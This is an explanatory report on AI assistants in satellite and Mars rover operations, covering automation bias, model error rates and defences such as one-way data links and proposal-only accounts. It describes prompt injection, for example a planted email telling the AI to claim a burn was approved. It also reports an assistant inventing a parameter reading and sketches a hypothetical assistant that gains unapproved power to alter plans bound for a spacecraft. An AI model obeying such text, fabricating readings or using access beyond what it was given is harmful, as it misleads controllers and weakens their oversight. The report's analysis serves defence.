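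Fiona takes requests in a chat window. If a user asks it to start the simulator, a language model picks the matching function, ordinary code runs it, and a language model puts the result into plain words. Fiona can also query the mission control system. In one published example, a user asked for information about a parameter and Fiona made up the answer, which its developers blame partly on the length of the conversation. In another, it retrieved the parameter correctly. In a real control room, an invented reading could lead a team to respond to a nonexistent fault or overlook a real one.

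Alex comes closest to a controller's job. It follows flight control procedures, which controllers normally carry out by hand. EUMETSAT also uses these procedures to test whether new control software is ready for a mission, and Alex's developers had such testing in mind. A program gives Alex one step at a time. The language model chooses and calls the tool each step requires, interprets the result and, at the end, summarises what happened. The design includes tools for operating satellite simulators and mission control systems.

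The demonstration was much simpler than this design. The developers put the procedure in a fixed file so that Alex would call the tools in the expected order, and they replaced the real tools with dummy versions, or stubs. Vicente and colleagues say the stubs did not affect the outcome. This is reasonable if the aim was to test whether the model picks the right tool for each step. But a test with stubs shows little about what Alex would do if the control system rejected a command, or if the telemetry did not change as the procedure specifies. Controllers have to watch for these problems when they run a procedure, so the demonstration is weak evidence that Alex could do their work.

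Alex is not connected to a satellite, and its safety depends on that, because its developers do not describe any point at which a person approves a step. If someone connected it to a live control system with working tools, the same model could presumably send real commands. Under the three-part test, it would then be commanding, even if people still called it a test assistant.

Sara has more freedom than Alex, but its task is further from flight operations. It reads a report of a software fault and tries to reproduce the fault, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. Its tools can send commands and read telemetry on simulators and test versions of the control system. In three published examples, Sara correctly checked a simulator's logs for a reported problem, recognised a request outside its abilities, and tested a reported fault by injecting a data packet and then reading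 a parameter. Feiteirinha and colleagues report that Sara showed potential in early tests to cut the time needed to reproduce a fault from days to hours.

### An assistant that sends the command itself

In *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*, Campanelli and Hiebl (2025) at the German Aerospace Center connected three agents to a NASA simulator for small satellites, which runs flight software and ground control software together. One agent compares telemetry with fixed rules, and another writes status summaries. The third, the procedure agent, diagnoses faults, proposes commands and sends them once an operator agrees.

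In one test by the researchers, an operator halves the output of a simulated solar panel. The battery voltage falls to 23.5 volts, below its limit of 24, and an alert appears. The operator asks for a diagnosis. The procedure agent checks the telemetry, retrieves the relevant procedure and suggests switching off a non-essential load. When the operator asks for a specific command, the agent displays one with the reasons for it and waits. After the operator clicks "Confirm", the agent sends the command through the ground software, and the battery drains more slowly.

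It is hard to judge from this how good the agent is at diagnosis. There was only one scenario, and the published account of the agent's reasoning refers to the "recently simulated panel degradation", which suggests it may have had a hint about the answer. Campanelli and Hiebl leave measurements of diagnostic accuracy, speed and the effectiveness of human approval to future work.

The procedure agent holds both the tool that asks the operator for confirmation and the tool that sends the command. Its instructions tell it always to ask first, so the operator has to click before anything happens. This looks like level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the researchers describe no separate check in the sending tool that would block an unconfirmed command. They conclude that operators keep ultimate authority, which is true as long as the agent follows its instructions. Because the agent can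 send commands, it does not fit this report's definition of an advisory system.

### How close each system is to a command

The table lists the systems by how close they are to sending a command, from furthest to nearest. "None described" means the developers mention no connection through which the system could send a command.

| System | What people receive | Status | Path to a command |
|---|---|---|---|
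| OCAI | Documents and data | In use on 14 missions in May 2025 | None described; its links retrieve information |
| Mofie | Written answers | Experiment | None described |
| SMAI | Alerts about known patterns | Beta at two control centres in May 2025 | None described; reads past telecommands |
| 4caster | Forecasts and unexpected readings | Developed for one mission | None described |
| AIIA | Similar incidents and likely causes | Beta at two control centres in May 2025 | None described |
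| ESA's anomaly assistant | Material on possible causes | Operational on two missions | None described |
| SpaceHMchat | Diagnoses and suggested repairs | Tested on a ground replica | None described; a person would have to turn a suggestion into commands |
| Fiona | Results of requests to control software | Experiment | Ordinary code runs the function that the model picks |
| Sara | A report on whether a fault can be reproduced | Experiment | Sends commands to simulators and test systems |
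| Alex | A summary of a completed procedure | Demonstrated with dummy tools | Designed to carry out procedures on simulators and control systems |
| German procedure agent | A diagnosis and a command to confirm | One simulated scenario | Sends the command itself after a click |

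## What did people and AI each do when a language model planned Mars rover drives?

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, on routes largely planned by Claude, Anthropic's language model. Engineers at JPL ran the trial. Claude wrote drive commands, but the published accounts describe no way for it to send anything to Mars. The agents in the previous section have sent commands only to simulators and test systems, whereas Claude's commands ran on a spacecraft that nobody could reach to repair.

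### From orbital images to wheel tracks

The rover starts a new set of instructions at each waypoint on its route. Rover planners normally choose the waypoints from images taken from orbit and by the rover. A bad route can end a mission. In 2009, the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out.

For the trial, the engineers set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to choose the waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that a single prompt was not enough, so the engineers also supplied data and lessons from years of driving the rover. According to JPL, Claude analysed pictures from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a NASA orbiter, together with slope data from elevation models, and identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.

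Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a path, critiqued the result and revised the waypoints. This review might catch a segment that crosses a visible boulder, but not a hazard too small to appear in the images. Claude wrote commands for the route in Rover Markup Language, a specialised language dating from the Spirit and Opportunity mission. JPL's map of the second drive marks seven waypoints, or about one every 35 metres, so apparently not every ten-metre segment became a waypoint. Neither organisation explains how the segments relate to the waypoints.

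The engineers ran the commands through the mission's daily simulator, which modelled more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made small changes. For the 10 December drive, human drivers set the opening stretch using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead, according to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*. The team then sent the plans to Mars. Kivrak, a student collaborator, told NASA that on an ordinary planning day the team locks the plan and reviews it once more before sending it to the rover.

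On Mars, the rover's navigation software, AutoNav, steered between the waypoints. It photographs the ground as the rover drives, builds a 3D map of hazards and chooses a course. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the options AutoNav compared at each moment on 10 December. The software could choose only paths inside "keep-in zones" marked in the plan, though NASA does not say who drew them. The rover's track stayed very close to the planned one.

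### Who could have stopped the drive?

| Step | Who or what did it | Power to stop the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying images, slope data and driving lessons | JPL engineers | Could call off the trial |
| Drawing and revising the route, writing commands | Claude | None described |
| Testing the commands | Simulator, run by engineers | Could reveal a problem for engineers to act on |
| Reviewing and changing the route | JPL engineers | Could reject the plan |
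| Sending the plan | Mission team | Could withhold it |
| Steering between waypoints | AutoNav, on the rover | Could avoid a hazard, or halt |

Before the uplink, the team could have refused Claude's route with little loss, because it had people who could plan the drive by hand and a parked rover can usually wait. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* that wildfires near JPL suspended Perseverance's operations for twelve days in January 2025, and the rover was driving again afterwards. Claude's plan therefore does well on the three-part test. It needed a separate release, the engineers had their own information to judge it by, and they could realistically refuse it.

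People had much less control over the rover after they sent the commands. The 10 December drive took two and a half hours. Because of the signal delay, even someone watching live data would have needed about forty minutes to stop the rover, and operators normally see the results of a drive only later.

The rover could stop itself much sooner. It compares successive camera images to measure how far it has moved, a method called visual odometry, so it can detect when its wheels are slipping. If the slip exceeds a set limit, the drive halts. In autumn 2024, this ended many drives early on a hill that the team had expected to be easy. The ground was loose, and drives kept halting even though the team had raised the slip limits.

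People set these limits and can also remove them. On 3 December 2024, visual odometry kept failing because the ground was so featureless, so the planners turned off the protection that would have stopped the rover when this happened. They replaced it with a check every 20 metres, which was sensible because the ground was firm and the rover was designed to be able to free itself after turning its wheels that far. Planners also choose whether AutoNav steers around obstacles, only stops in front of them, or follows the path from Earth regardless. By 11 December 2025, the rover had covered about 75% of its total distance with AutoNav steering around obstacles and 23% with it following the path from Earth regardless.

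A drive plan can therefore weaken the rover's protection as well as set its route. Neither JPL nor Anthropic says whether Claude's commands could include settings that weaken this protection. If they could, an engineer who checked only the waypoints on a map would have missed something important.

AutoNav was the only software with delegated authority during the drives. The team had openly allowed it to steer within the plan's zones and limits. Claude had no command authority, but it had considerable effective authority over the route because most of its choices survived the review. This authority was also open, since JPL had decided to let Claude choose the waypoints.

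### Two accounts of the same drives

JPL's press release describes a route made "without the input of human route planners" by an AI that used "the same imagery and data that human planners rely on". Anthropic's account differs on both points. It says the engineers also had ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen. These showed the sand ripples lining a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had.

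The two accounts can be partly reconciled. JPL may have meant that no person drew Claude's waypoints and that human planners use the same orbital images. But someone who read only the press release would probably conclude that Claude had everything a human planner has and that no planner touched the result. In its caption to the route map, NASA also contradicts that impression by crediting human drivers with the opening stretch on 10 December.

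Anthropic had little reason to invent a correction to its own model's work, so its account is probably the more reliable on this point. Its description of the changes as "minor" deserves more caution, because Anthropic has an interest in describing them that way and neither organisation has published the route before and after the changes.

The accounts also describe the simulation differently. JPL says it was meant to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic says it checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards. The simulator may well have done both, but a compatible command can still send a rover into sand. Even a hazard check depends on how well the simulator represents the ground, which the figure of 500,000 variables does not measure. Anthropic does not say whether the simulation flagged the narrow corridor before the engineers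 noticed it.

There is a smaller discrepancy over distance. Anthropic refers to a path of about 400 metres, while JPL's figures add up to 456. Anthropic may have left out the stretch that people planned, or rounded down.

### Why the engineers noticed the ripples

The engineers improved the route because they had pictures that Claude lacked. With only the orbital images, they might well have accepted the corridor as Claude drew it. The correction is good evidence that review can work when reviewers have independent information, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a mistake in Claude's reading of images that they and Claude both had.

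The obvious way for JPL to improve Claude's routes is to give it the ground-level images too. Claude would probably then plan better around sand ripples, but the engineers would no longer have images that it lacked, which let them correct it this time. They would have to check its routes using their own reading of the same images, or find another source.

Longer drives would cause a similar problem. Vandi Verma, a JPL roboticist on the Perseverance team, expects generative AI to help rovers with "kilometer-scale drives while minimizing operator workload". Pictures a rover takes before setting off show the nearby ground best, which is presumably why the drivers used them for the start of the 10 December route. For the far end of a kilometre-long drive, the engineers might have only the orbital images the AI had already used. AutoNav would still examine the ground up close, but Anthropic notes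 that AutoNav cannot plan very far ahead.

Experienced people also misjudge Martian ground. The loose hill of autumn 2024 looked much like places that Perseverance and the older Curiosity rover had crossed without difficulty. Human review of Claude's routes would sometimes fail in the same way, and one published correction is not enough to show how often. It is also unclear how much this correction mattered. Without it, the rover might have driven into the ripples, or AutoNav might have steered around them.

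### How strong is the evidence?

The two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, went well but were not especially long for Perseverance. Maimone and colleagues report that by August 2025 the rover had driven more than 219 metres on 37 separate days, with a one-day record of about 412 metres. People had planned all those routes, so the mission was already making drives of this length regularly with human planners. The engineers' changes and AutoNav also contributed to the result, so it is hard to judge how well Claude did its part.

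A better test would have Claude and human planners plan the same drives. Reviewers, without knowing who had planned each route, could then count the corrections it needed. JPL does not appear to have published such a comparison.

Anthropic reports the engineers' estimate that Claude would halve route-planning time, but doesn't give any hours. It is unclear whether the estimate includes preparing the background material and reviewing the output. According to Kivrak, a whole planning day takes about six hours, but that covers all the rover's activities, not just driving.

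Even a smaller saving could be valuable. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left Perseverance's robotic operations team, which cut its size by about half, and JPL replaced only 40% of them because of budget cuts. But a team this short of people also has less time to check an AI's output. Anthropic suggests that some of the time saved on drawing routes would go into planning more drives. If all of it did, each route might get less scrutiny than these two did.

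There seems to be no technical paper on the drives. *Roving on the Edge*, which Verma co-wrote, covers the period when they took place, but it discusses AutoNav at length and not the AI-planned routes. *AI for Science* (Mercer, 2026), a set of slides by the chief technologist of NASA's science directorate, lists the 8 December route but cites only a paper on AutoNav. In November 2026, *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) still cited JPL's press release as its source for the drives.

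There is also no clear evidence that JPL has used the method again. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), published in October, describes AutoNav plotting a course between "waypoints selected by rover planners on Earth". This suggests that people still normally choose the waypoints, although a press release about a distance record could easily omit an occasional AI-planned drive.

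In Ho and colleagues' system, by contrast, a conventional search algorithm plans routes for a simulated lunar rover. A language model explains the routes to scientists and reruns the planner when the scientists want to try a change, such as a later start. The researchers think people are more likely to trust a language model in this role because it does not directly influence the planner's decisions.

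The model can still influence the scientists, and its explanations were not always accurate. Its answers scored 90.9% for faithfulness to the planner's results and the mission documents when the assistant was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 65.3% when it was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each model graded the other's answers, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. A scientist who relied on a wrong explanation could reject a good route or approve one that did not do what they expected.

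## How can an advisory system gain authority that nobody gave it?

An advisory system can gain as much influence as Claude had over Perseverance's route without anyone deciding that it should. This tends to happen gradually, because the advice is mostly good and checking it takes time.

Experiments on flight controllers or astronauts who receive AI advice are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from studies of airline pilots, students and doctors. Like controllers, pilots monitor instruments and follow procedures, but controllers have colleagues at other consoles and often have more time.

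### Following advice by habit

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice even though better information is available.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether people miss events that an automated aid fails to flag and whether they follow its wrong recommendations. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with instruments alone. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. It was usually right, and the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded about 59% of the time, while students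 without it responded to the same events about 97% of the time. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases, even though their instruments contradicted it.

Professionals make the same errors as students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits flew scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Some pilots later "remembered" instrument readings that would have confirmed the automation's advice but had never appeared. A controller's sincere recollection that the telemetry supported an AI's diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that it did. A record of which displays the controller opened would be better evidence.

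Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that both novices and experts become complacent about automation, and that simple practice does not eliminate the problem. This happens when other tasks compete for the person's attention, as they often do at a console.

The effect also depends on what the automation does. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. A flight control team might therefore cope better with the failure of a tool that displays evidence than with the failure of one that recommends a command.

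### Language models and experts

Some of the best experiments on language-model advice have tested doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored about 73%, against 85% for the others. Both groups received equally good advice on the other three cases, so the gap on the flawed ones was probably wider. All the physicians had taken a course on using AI, but it evidently did not keep the errors from misleading them.

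Good advice can help experts. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, randomly assigned 92 physicians to work with or without a language model. Those who had it scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case, time that a busy control room may not have.

People also reject or ignore good advice. In an earlier trial of 50 physicians by Goh's group, those who could consult a language model scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, while the model alone scored about 92%. Some physicians with access may not have known how to question the model well, but many seem to have kept their own diagnosis when the model's was better. Frequent false alarms also helped discourage mission teams from using ESOC's earlier forecasting tools. A controller can lose a spacecraft by ignoring a correct warning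 as well as by following a bad recommendation, so teaching controllers to distrust AI in general would be a poor remedy.

Some evidence suggests that accountability helps. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, which made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This finding came from a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Adding a signature box to an approval form probably does little by itself.

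Experience may help too, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. An operator who has senior controllers approve the system's advice can expect fewer errors, but still many when the advice is wrong.

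### When one suggestion becomes the default

How software gives advice can change what experts do with it. For *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy had 30 airline pilots reroute flights around bad weather on a desktop computer. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and all of them could see the same weather data. Ten sketched their own routes while the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

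In one case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers knew that the computer's suggested route was poor. It ran east, between two severe thunderstorms that might merge, because the software treated the weather forecast as certain. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the route chose it, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and one of the ten who could only sketch routes. With groups this small, chance could explain the difference between four and one.

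The pilots examined alternatives to the computer's suggestion. Of the ten who received it automatically, nine worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the ten who could only sketch. Several rejected a western route because it had moderate turbulence towards the end, and went back to the computer's route. They showed no sign of considering that the forecast for the eastern route might be wrong. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

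A flight control team could do the same with a recommended burn by finding one flaw in each alternative and never looking for one in the recommendation. The team's log would show that it had considered several options, which would probably reassure a reviewer.

Pilots who drew their own routes noticed things that the others missed. In an easier case, these ten pilots had to zoom in on the map to choose each leg, so they could see how close the shortest route came to a storm. Six of them chose routes farther from the storm. Eighteen of the other 20 pilots took the computer's route, mostly after checking it on a map of the whole country. Layton and colleagues had not predicted this difference. They admit that, as designers, they had missed the same uncertainty in the forecast as the pilots who relied on the computer.

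Working by hand also had disadvantages. In another case the computer's route was better, and 19 of the 20 pilots with access to it chose it. Four of the ten who could only sketch went round the other side of the storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. In the Cheyenne case, the pilot who sketched the poor eastern route thought of it without the computer's help.

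### What a summary leaves out

A controller can at least reject a recommendation. A summary is harder to resist because it determines what people discuss in the first place.

Suppose a satellite logs 300 events overnight and an AI puts 12 of them in the morning report. The team may examine all 12 carefully, but the AI has in effect decided that the other 288 need no discussion. One of those might be a brief rise in the current drawn by a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the satellite, and the team would not get the chance to judge whether it mattered. A controller who checks the report for mistakes will naturally check the 12 items in it. To find an omission, the controller has to go back to the full log, which the report was meant to avoid.

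A model update can make omissions more common without any obvious sign. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, compares OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol with its predecessor. The new model gained two points on the firm's overall index but lost 14 on a test of answering questions about software, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Summarising a satellite's event log is a different task, but a team that upgraded its assistant because of the higher overall score could well have ended up with worse reports.

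### Running out of time

The debris example showed how a short deadline can leave a manager with little choice but to agree to the AI's recommendation. Controllers can also create the time shortage themselves if they wait for the AI's analysis and begin their own only when the AI's looks wrong. By then, it may be too late to work out an alternative.

The number of recommendations matters as much as the deadline for each one. A controller who spends an entire eight-hour shift reviewing an AI's recommendations has two minutes for each if there are 240, but only 48 seconds if there are 600.

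Now suppose that a proper check, in which the controller opens the telemetry and the relevant procedure, takes five minutes and always reveals a mistake. The controller can do 96 of these in a shift and has to approve the rest unchecked. Suppose also that 2% of the recommendations are wrong:

| Recommendations in a shift | Time for each | Share properly checked | Wrong | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
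| 240 | 2 minutes | 40% | about 5 | about 2 | about 3 |
| 600 | 48 seconds | 16% | 12 | about 2 | about 10 |

The controller catches about two mistakes either way, because the number of proper checks stays the same. With two and a half times as many recommendations, the controller misses more than three times as many mistakes. A real controller would do better by choosing the riskiest recommendations to check, and worse when tired or busy with other work. This matters to an operator that wants the same team to fly twice as many missions, because the AI can produce more recommendations much more easily than the team can review them.

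Astronauts far from Earth might have to act on an AI's advice before anyone on Earth could check it. Mavrakis, Law and Shum, in *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges*, propose that crews use onboard AI to diagnose faults. Late in a long voyage, a crew that doubted a diagnosis might wait 44 minutes for a second opinion from Earth, which would be too long for some faults. The paper reports no experiment, so how often a crew would accept a wrong diagnosis is unknown.

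### Why mistakes are harder to notice in current models

People learn how far to trust an adviser partly by seeing its mistakes. The best language models now make few mistakes on simple tasks, and those can be hard to anticipate.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four that tested the same skill with small changes. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. If each of these five models answered every question in a group four times, it would get all 16 answers right 85.8% of the time on average, by the paper's calculation.

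This gap makes it hard for a flight control team to judge an assistant from a trial. Among the 12 best models, a model that failed one question in a group was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the other three, and it usually got those three right every time. A team could therefore get good answers to several versions of a question in a trial, then a wrong answer to the next version during a real fault.

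Repeating the question does not necessarily help either. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, was right on 97.8% of single tries and at least once in four tries 97.9% of the time, so when it was wrong, it was nearly always wrong again. A controller who got a wrong answer and asked again would probably get the same answer and might take the agreement as confirmation. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, was right on 68.7% of single tries and at least once in four tries 83.6% of the time, so repeating a question would expose more of its mistakes.

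Controllers can't rely on their own sense of what is difficult to judge when a model will be right. Kelly and colleagues found that the types of question people got wrong most often tended to be the ones models got right, with a correlation of −0.64. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always managed, but found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, which gave the models trouble. An engineer who has seen a model reason correctly through a complicated power fault might wrongly assume that it can also read a value off a plot.

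In about 8% of their wrong answers, the models solved a familiar version of the problem and missed a detail the researchers had changed. A new fault that closely resembles a well-known one might cause the same kind of mistake.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so these percentages don't predict error rates in mission control. Individual volunteers correctly answered about 91% of the original questions in each group, less than the best models scored on a single try.

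### Guessing

If a model replies that it does not know, the controller can look for the answer elsewhere, but a confident guess gives the controller no reason to do so. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

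The rates differ greatly between models. The figures for OpenAI's models come from the firm's November article on GPT-6.2. Those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the two lowest rates come from the test's own page. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Guessing rate |
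|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A model with a high rate can still get most of its answers right, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess. The highest accuracy on the test is 79%, for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower, so it failed to answer at least 21% of the questions correctly. If it guessed on 59% of those, at least 12% of all its answers were wrong. An assistant that can search a mission's documents should do better than this on questions the documents cover. On other questions, its tendency to guess would matter a great deal.

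Controllers might learn from experience how much an assistant guesses, but a software update can make that experience misleading, even if the assistant's screen looks the same. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. That was an improvement, but another update could raise the rate. Even changing the effort setting may matter, judging by the two figures for Gemini 4 Carbon.

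The wording of an answer is not a reliable guide either. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. A team that switched suppliers could lose a warning sign it had come to rely on. The researchers did not measure how often the models expressed doubt when they were right, so it is unclear how good a sign this was. An AI classified the responses, and a second AI that repeated the classification found a smaller difference, with 26% for Anthropic's models.

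### Losing the skill to disagree

A controller needs practice to recognise a bad recommendation, and an advisory system that works well takes away much of that practice. Some evidence for this comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed, but the doctors were experienced and the comparison covered only a few months on either side.

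Spacecraft teams could lose skills less visibly through staff turnover. The engineers who reviewed Claude's routes for Perseverance had planned many drives themselves. If an AI drew most of the routes for several years, new engineers would learn mainly by reviewing its work. They might become good at spotting its usual mistakes but be unable to plan a difficult drive themselves. They would still have the right to reject the AI's route, but if the drive was difficult, they would have to leave the rover parked.

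### From reading to writing

In all these cases, people still approve what the software proposes. A tool can also gain a technical path to the spacecraft through a series of small changes that each make somebody's work easier.

An assistant might start out able to read telemetry and procedures but unable to change anything. The operator's safety review approves it on that basis. Controllers soon tire of copying its draft plans into the planning system, so an engineer allows it to save drafts there. The planning system often rejects plans over trivial formatting errors, so a few months later the assistant gets permission to correct those errors, including in plans that people have already approved. The following year, a different team sets up the planning system to send approved plans to the ground station automatically, which saves the night shift a tedious job.

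The assistant can now change a plan after a person has approved it, and the changed plan will go to the spacecraft. Nobody decided to give the assistant command authority. The engineer who let it correct formatting knew a person would still send each plan, and the team that automated sending assumed an approved plan could no longer change.

There seems to be no public account of this happening in a control room, but some of the conditions for it already exist. Telespazio Germany's platform, for example, combines AI tools with satellite control. In the hypothetical case, the safety review would still describe the assistant as read-only. To find the mistake, someone would have to check the assistant's account permissions and trace every program that uses the files it can change.

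## What keeps a recommendation from reaching the spacecraft as a command?

The assistant that corrected approved plans in the hypothetical case never disobeyed anyone. Nobody had noticed that its account could change files that went to the spacecraft. The surest way to prevent this is to give an advisory system no means of sending or changing a command, whatever its instructions are, because engineers can inspect accounts, network connections and keys directly but can only test a sample of what a language model might do.

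Suppose the AI responds to the earlier debris warning by recommending a ten-second burn twelve hours before the close approach. On a 500-kilogram satellite with a one-newton thruster, the burn would change the speed by only 2 centimetres per second, but by the time the debris arrived, the satellite would be about 2.6 kilometres along its orbit from where it would otherwise have been. The recommendation has to pass through a network, an approval, a radio link and the satellite's own software before the thruster fires, and engineers can put a barrier at each of these.

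### One-way copies of telemetry

The AI needs telemetry and tracking data to recommend a burn, but it does not need a connection into the control system. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators to push data out of the control network to the AI without giving it persistent access to that network. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other US and allied agencies for infrastructure such as dams and water treatment plants, but mission control has much the same problem.

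In a control centre, a program could copy telemetry every few seconds to a separate server, where the AI would read it. A data diode can make this link one-way in hardware, because it has only a transmitter on the telemetry side and only a receiver on the AI's side. An attacker who takes over the AI's server then cannot use the telemetry feed to reach the command system. The operations team can also switch the AI off without interrupting its own work.

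The AI can't request an extra measurement, and its copy of the data may be out of date. A burn proposal should therefore give the time of the data it is based on.

### An account that can only propose

With a strictly one-way system, the team would have to retype every recommendation, so most operators will want some way for the AI to send recommendations back to the command system. The AI's account there should only be able to submit proposals. It should hold no command credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that the system accepts as proof of the sender's identity).

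CISA recommends logging the AI under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. This also affects what the AI can do, because an AI running inside a controller's login session inherits the controller's permissions, and the command system can't tell the two apart. Similarly, if a whole shift shares one console login, a rule requiring two approvals does little, because the system can't confirm that they came from different people.

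An operator can test whether the AI has access other than through its own account by disabling that account in a simulation and checking whether the AI can still submit or change anything.

### When a document misleads the model

A language model typically receives its instructions, the controller's question and any retrieved documents as a single text. Developers train models to treat these parts differently, but models do not do so reliably. If a document contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it. Attackers can exploit this by planting such a sentence where the model will read it. This technique is called prompt injection, and CISA lists it among the security risks specific to AI.

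In the burn example, an email that appears to come from the tracking service might contain an instruction for the AI to report that the manager has already approved the manoeuvre. Text can also mislead the AI without being malicious. A ten-year-old anomaly report might include a rule that operators must always switch to the backup thrusters before a burn, which was good advice until the team fixed the fault.

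EUMETSAT's experimental agent Sara investigates fault reports and chooses its commands after reading them, so anyone who writes a report has some influence over what Sara sends. Vicente and colleagues explain that its systems are on an offline network. This makes it hard for outsiders to connect, but it doesn't stop a report's wording from influencing Sara. The main protection is that Sara's commands go to simulators and test systems, where a mistake can't harm a satellite.

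An advisory model that has been misled can misuse whatever access it has, but it can't use a password it was never given. If its account can only submit proposals, the most it can do to the command system is submit bad ones, perhaps a great many of them. Filters that look for suspicious text are also worth having, but an attacker needs only one wording that gets past them, while the lack of credentials limits the model whatever the wording.

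Limits on the AI's access do less to protect the people who read its output. A misled model can give a convincing but false reason for a burn, and the proposal will look like any other. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent plausible information. Even if the AI cannot send commands, the team still has to judge whether its proposal is sound.

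### A form with limits

The AI should submit the burn on a form with fixed fields, and ordinary software should check each field before a person sees it. For the example burn, the form might look like this:

| Field | The AI's entry | The software rejects the form if |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Collision-avoidance burn | The command is not on the approved list |
| Start | 12 hours before the close approach | The team would have no chance to cancel |
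| Direction | Forward along the orbit | The direction is not one of those listed |
| Duration | 10 seconds | It is longer than 30 seconds |
| Data used | Tracking and telemetry, with times | The data are missing or more than six hours old |

The approved list prevents the AI from proposing a command that nobody meant it to propose, such as one that turns off fault protection. The limits catch large errors, such as 100 seconds instead of 10, but would not catch 20 seconds instead of 10, because both values are within the limits.

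The form also reduces the information the AI needs. The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that supports government space programmes, advises extreme care with command dictionaries because such documents can help an attacker. NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (2022) mentions the bit patterns of critical commands as information a mission may need to protect. To fill in the form, the AI needs only the names and permitted values of a few commands. The command system can later convert an approved form into bits, in a step the AI cannot access.

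A controller can bypass these safeguards by copying and pasting, even if the AI has no connection to the command system. Suppose the software rejects the AI's proposal for a 40-second burn, but the AI's chat window still displays the full command. The controller copies it into the command console, which accepts it as the controller's own work. The limits on AI proposals no longer apply, and the controller is logged as the author.

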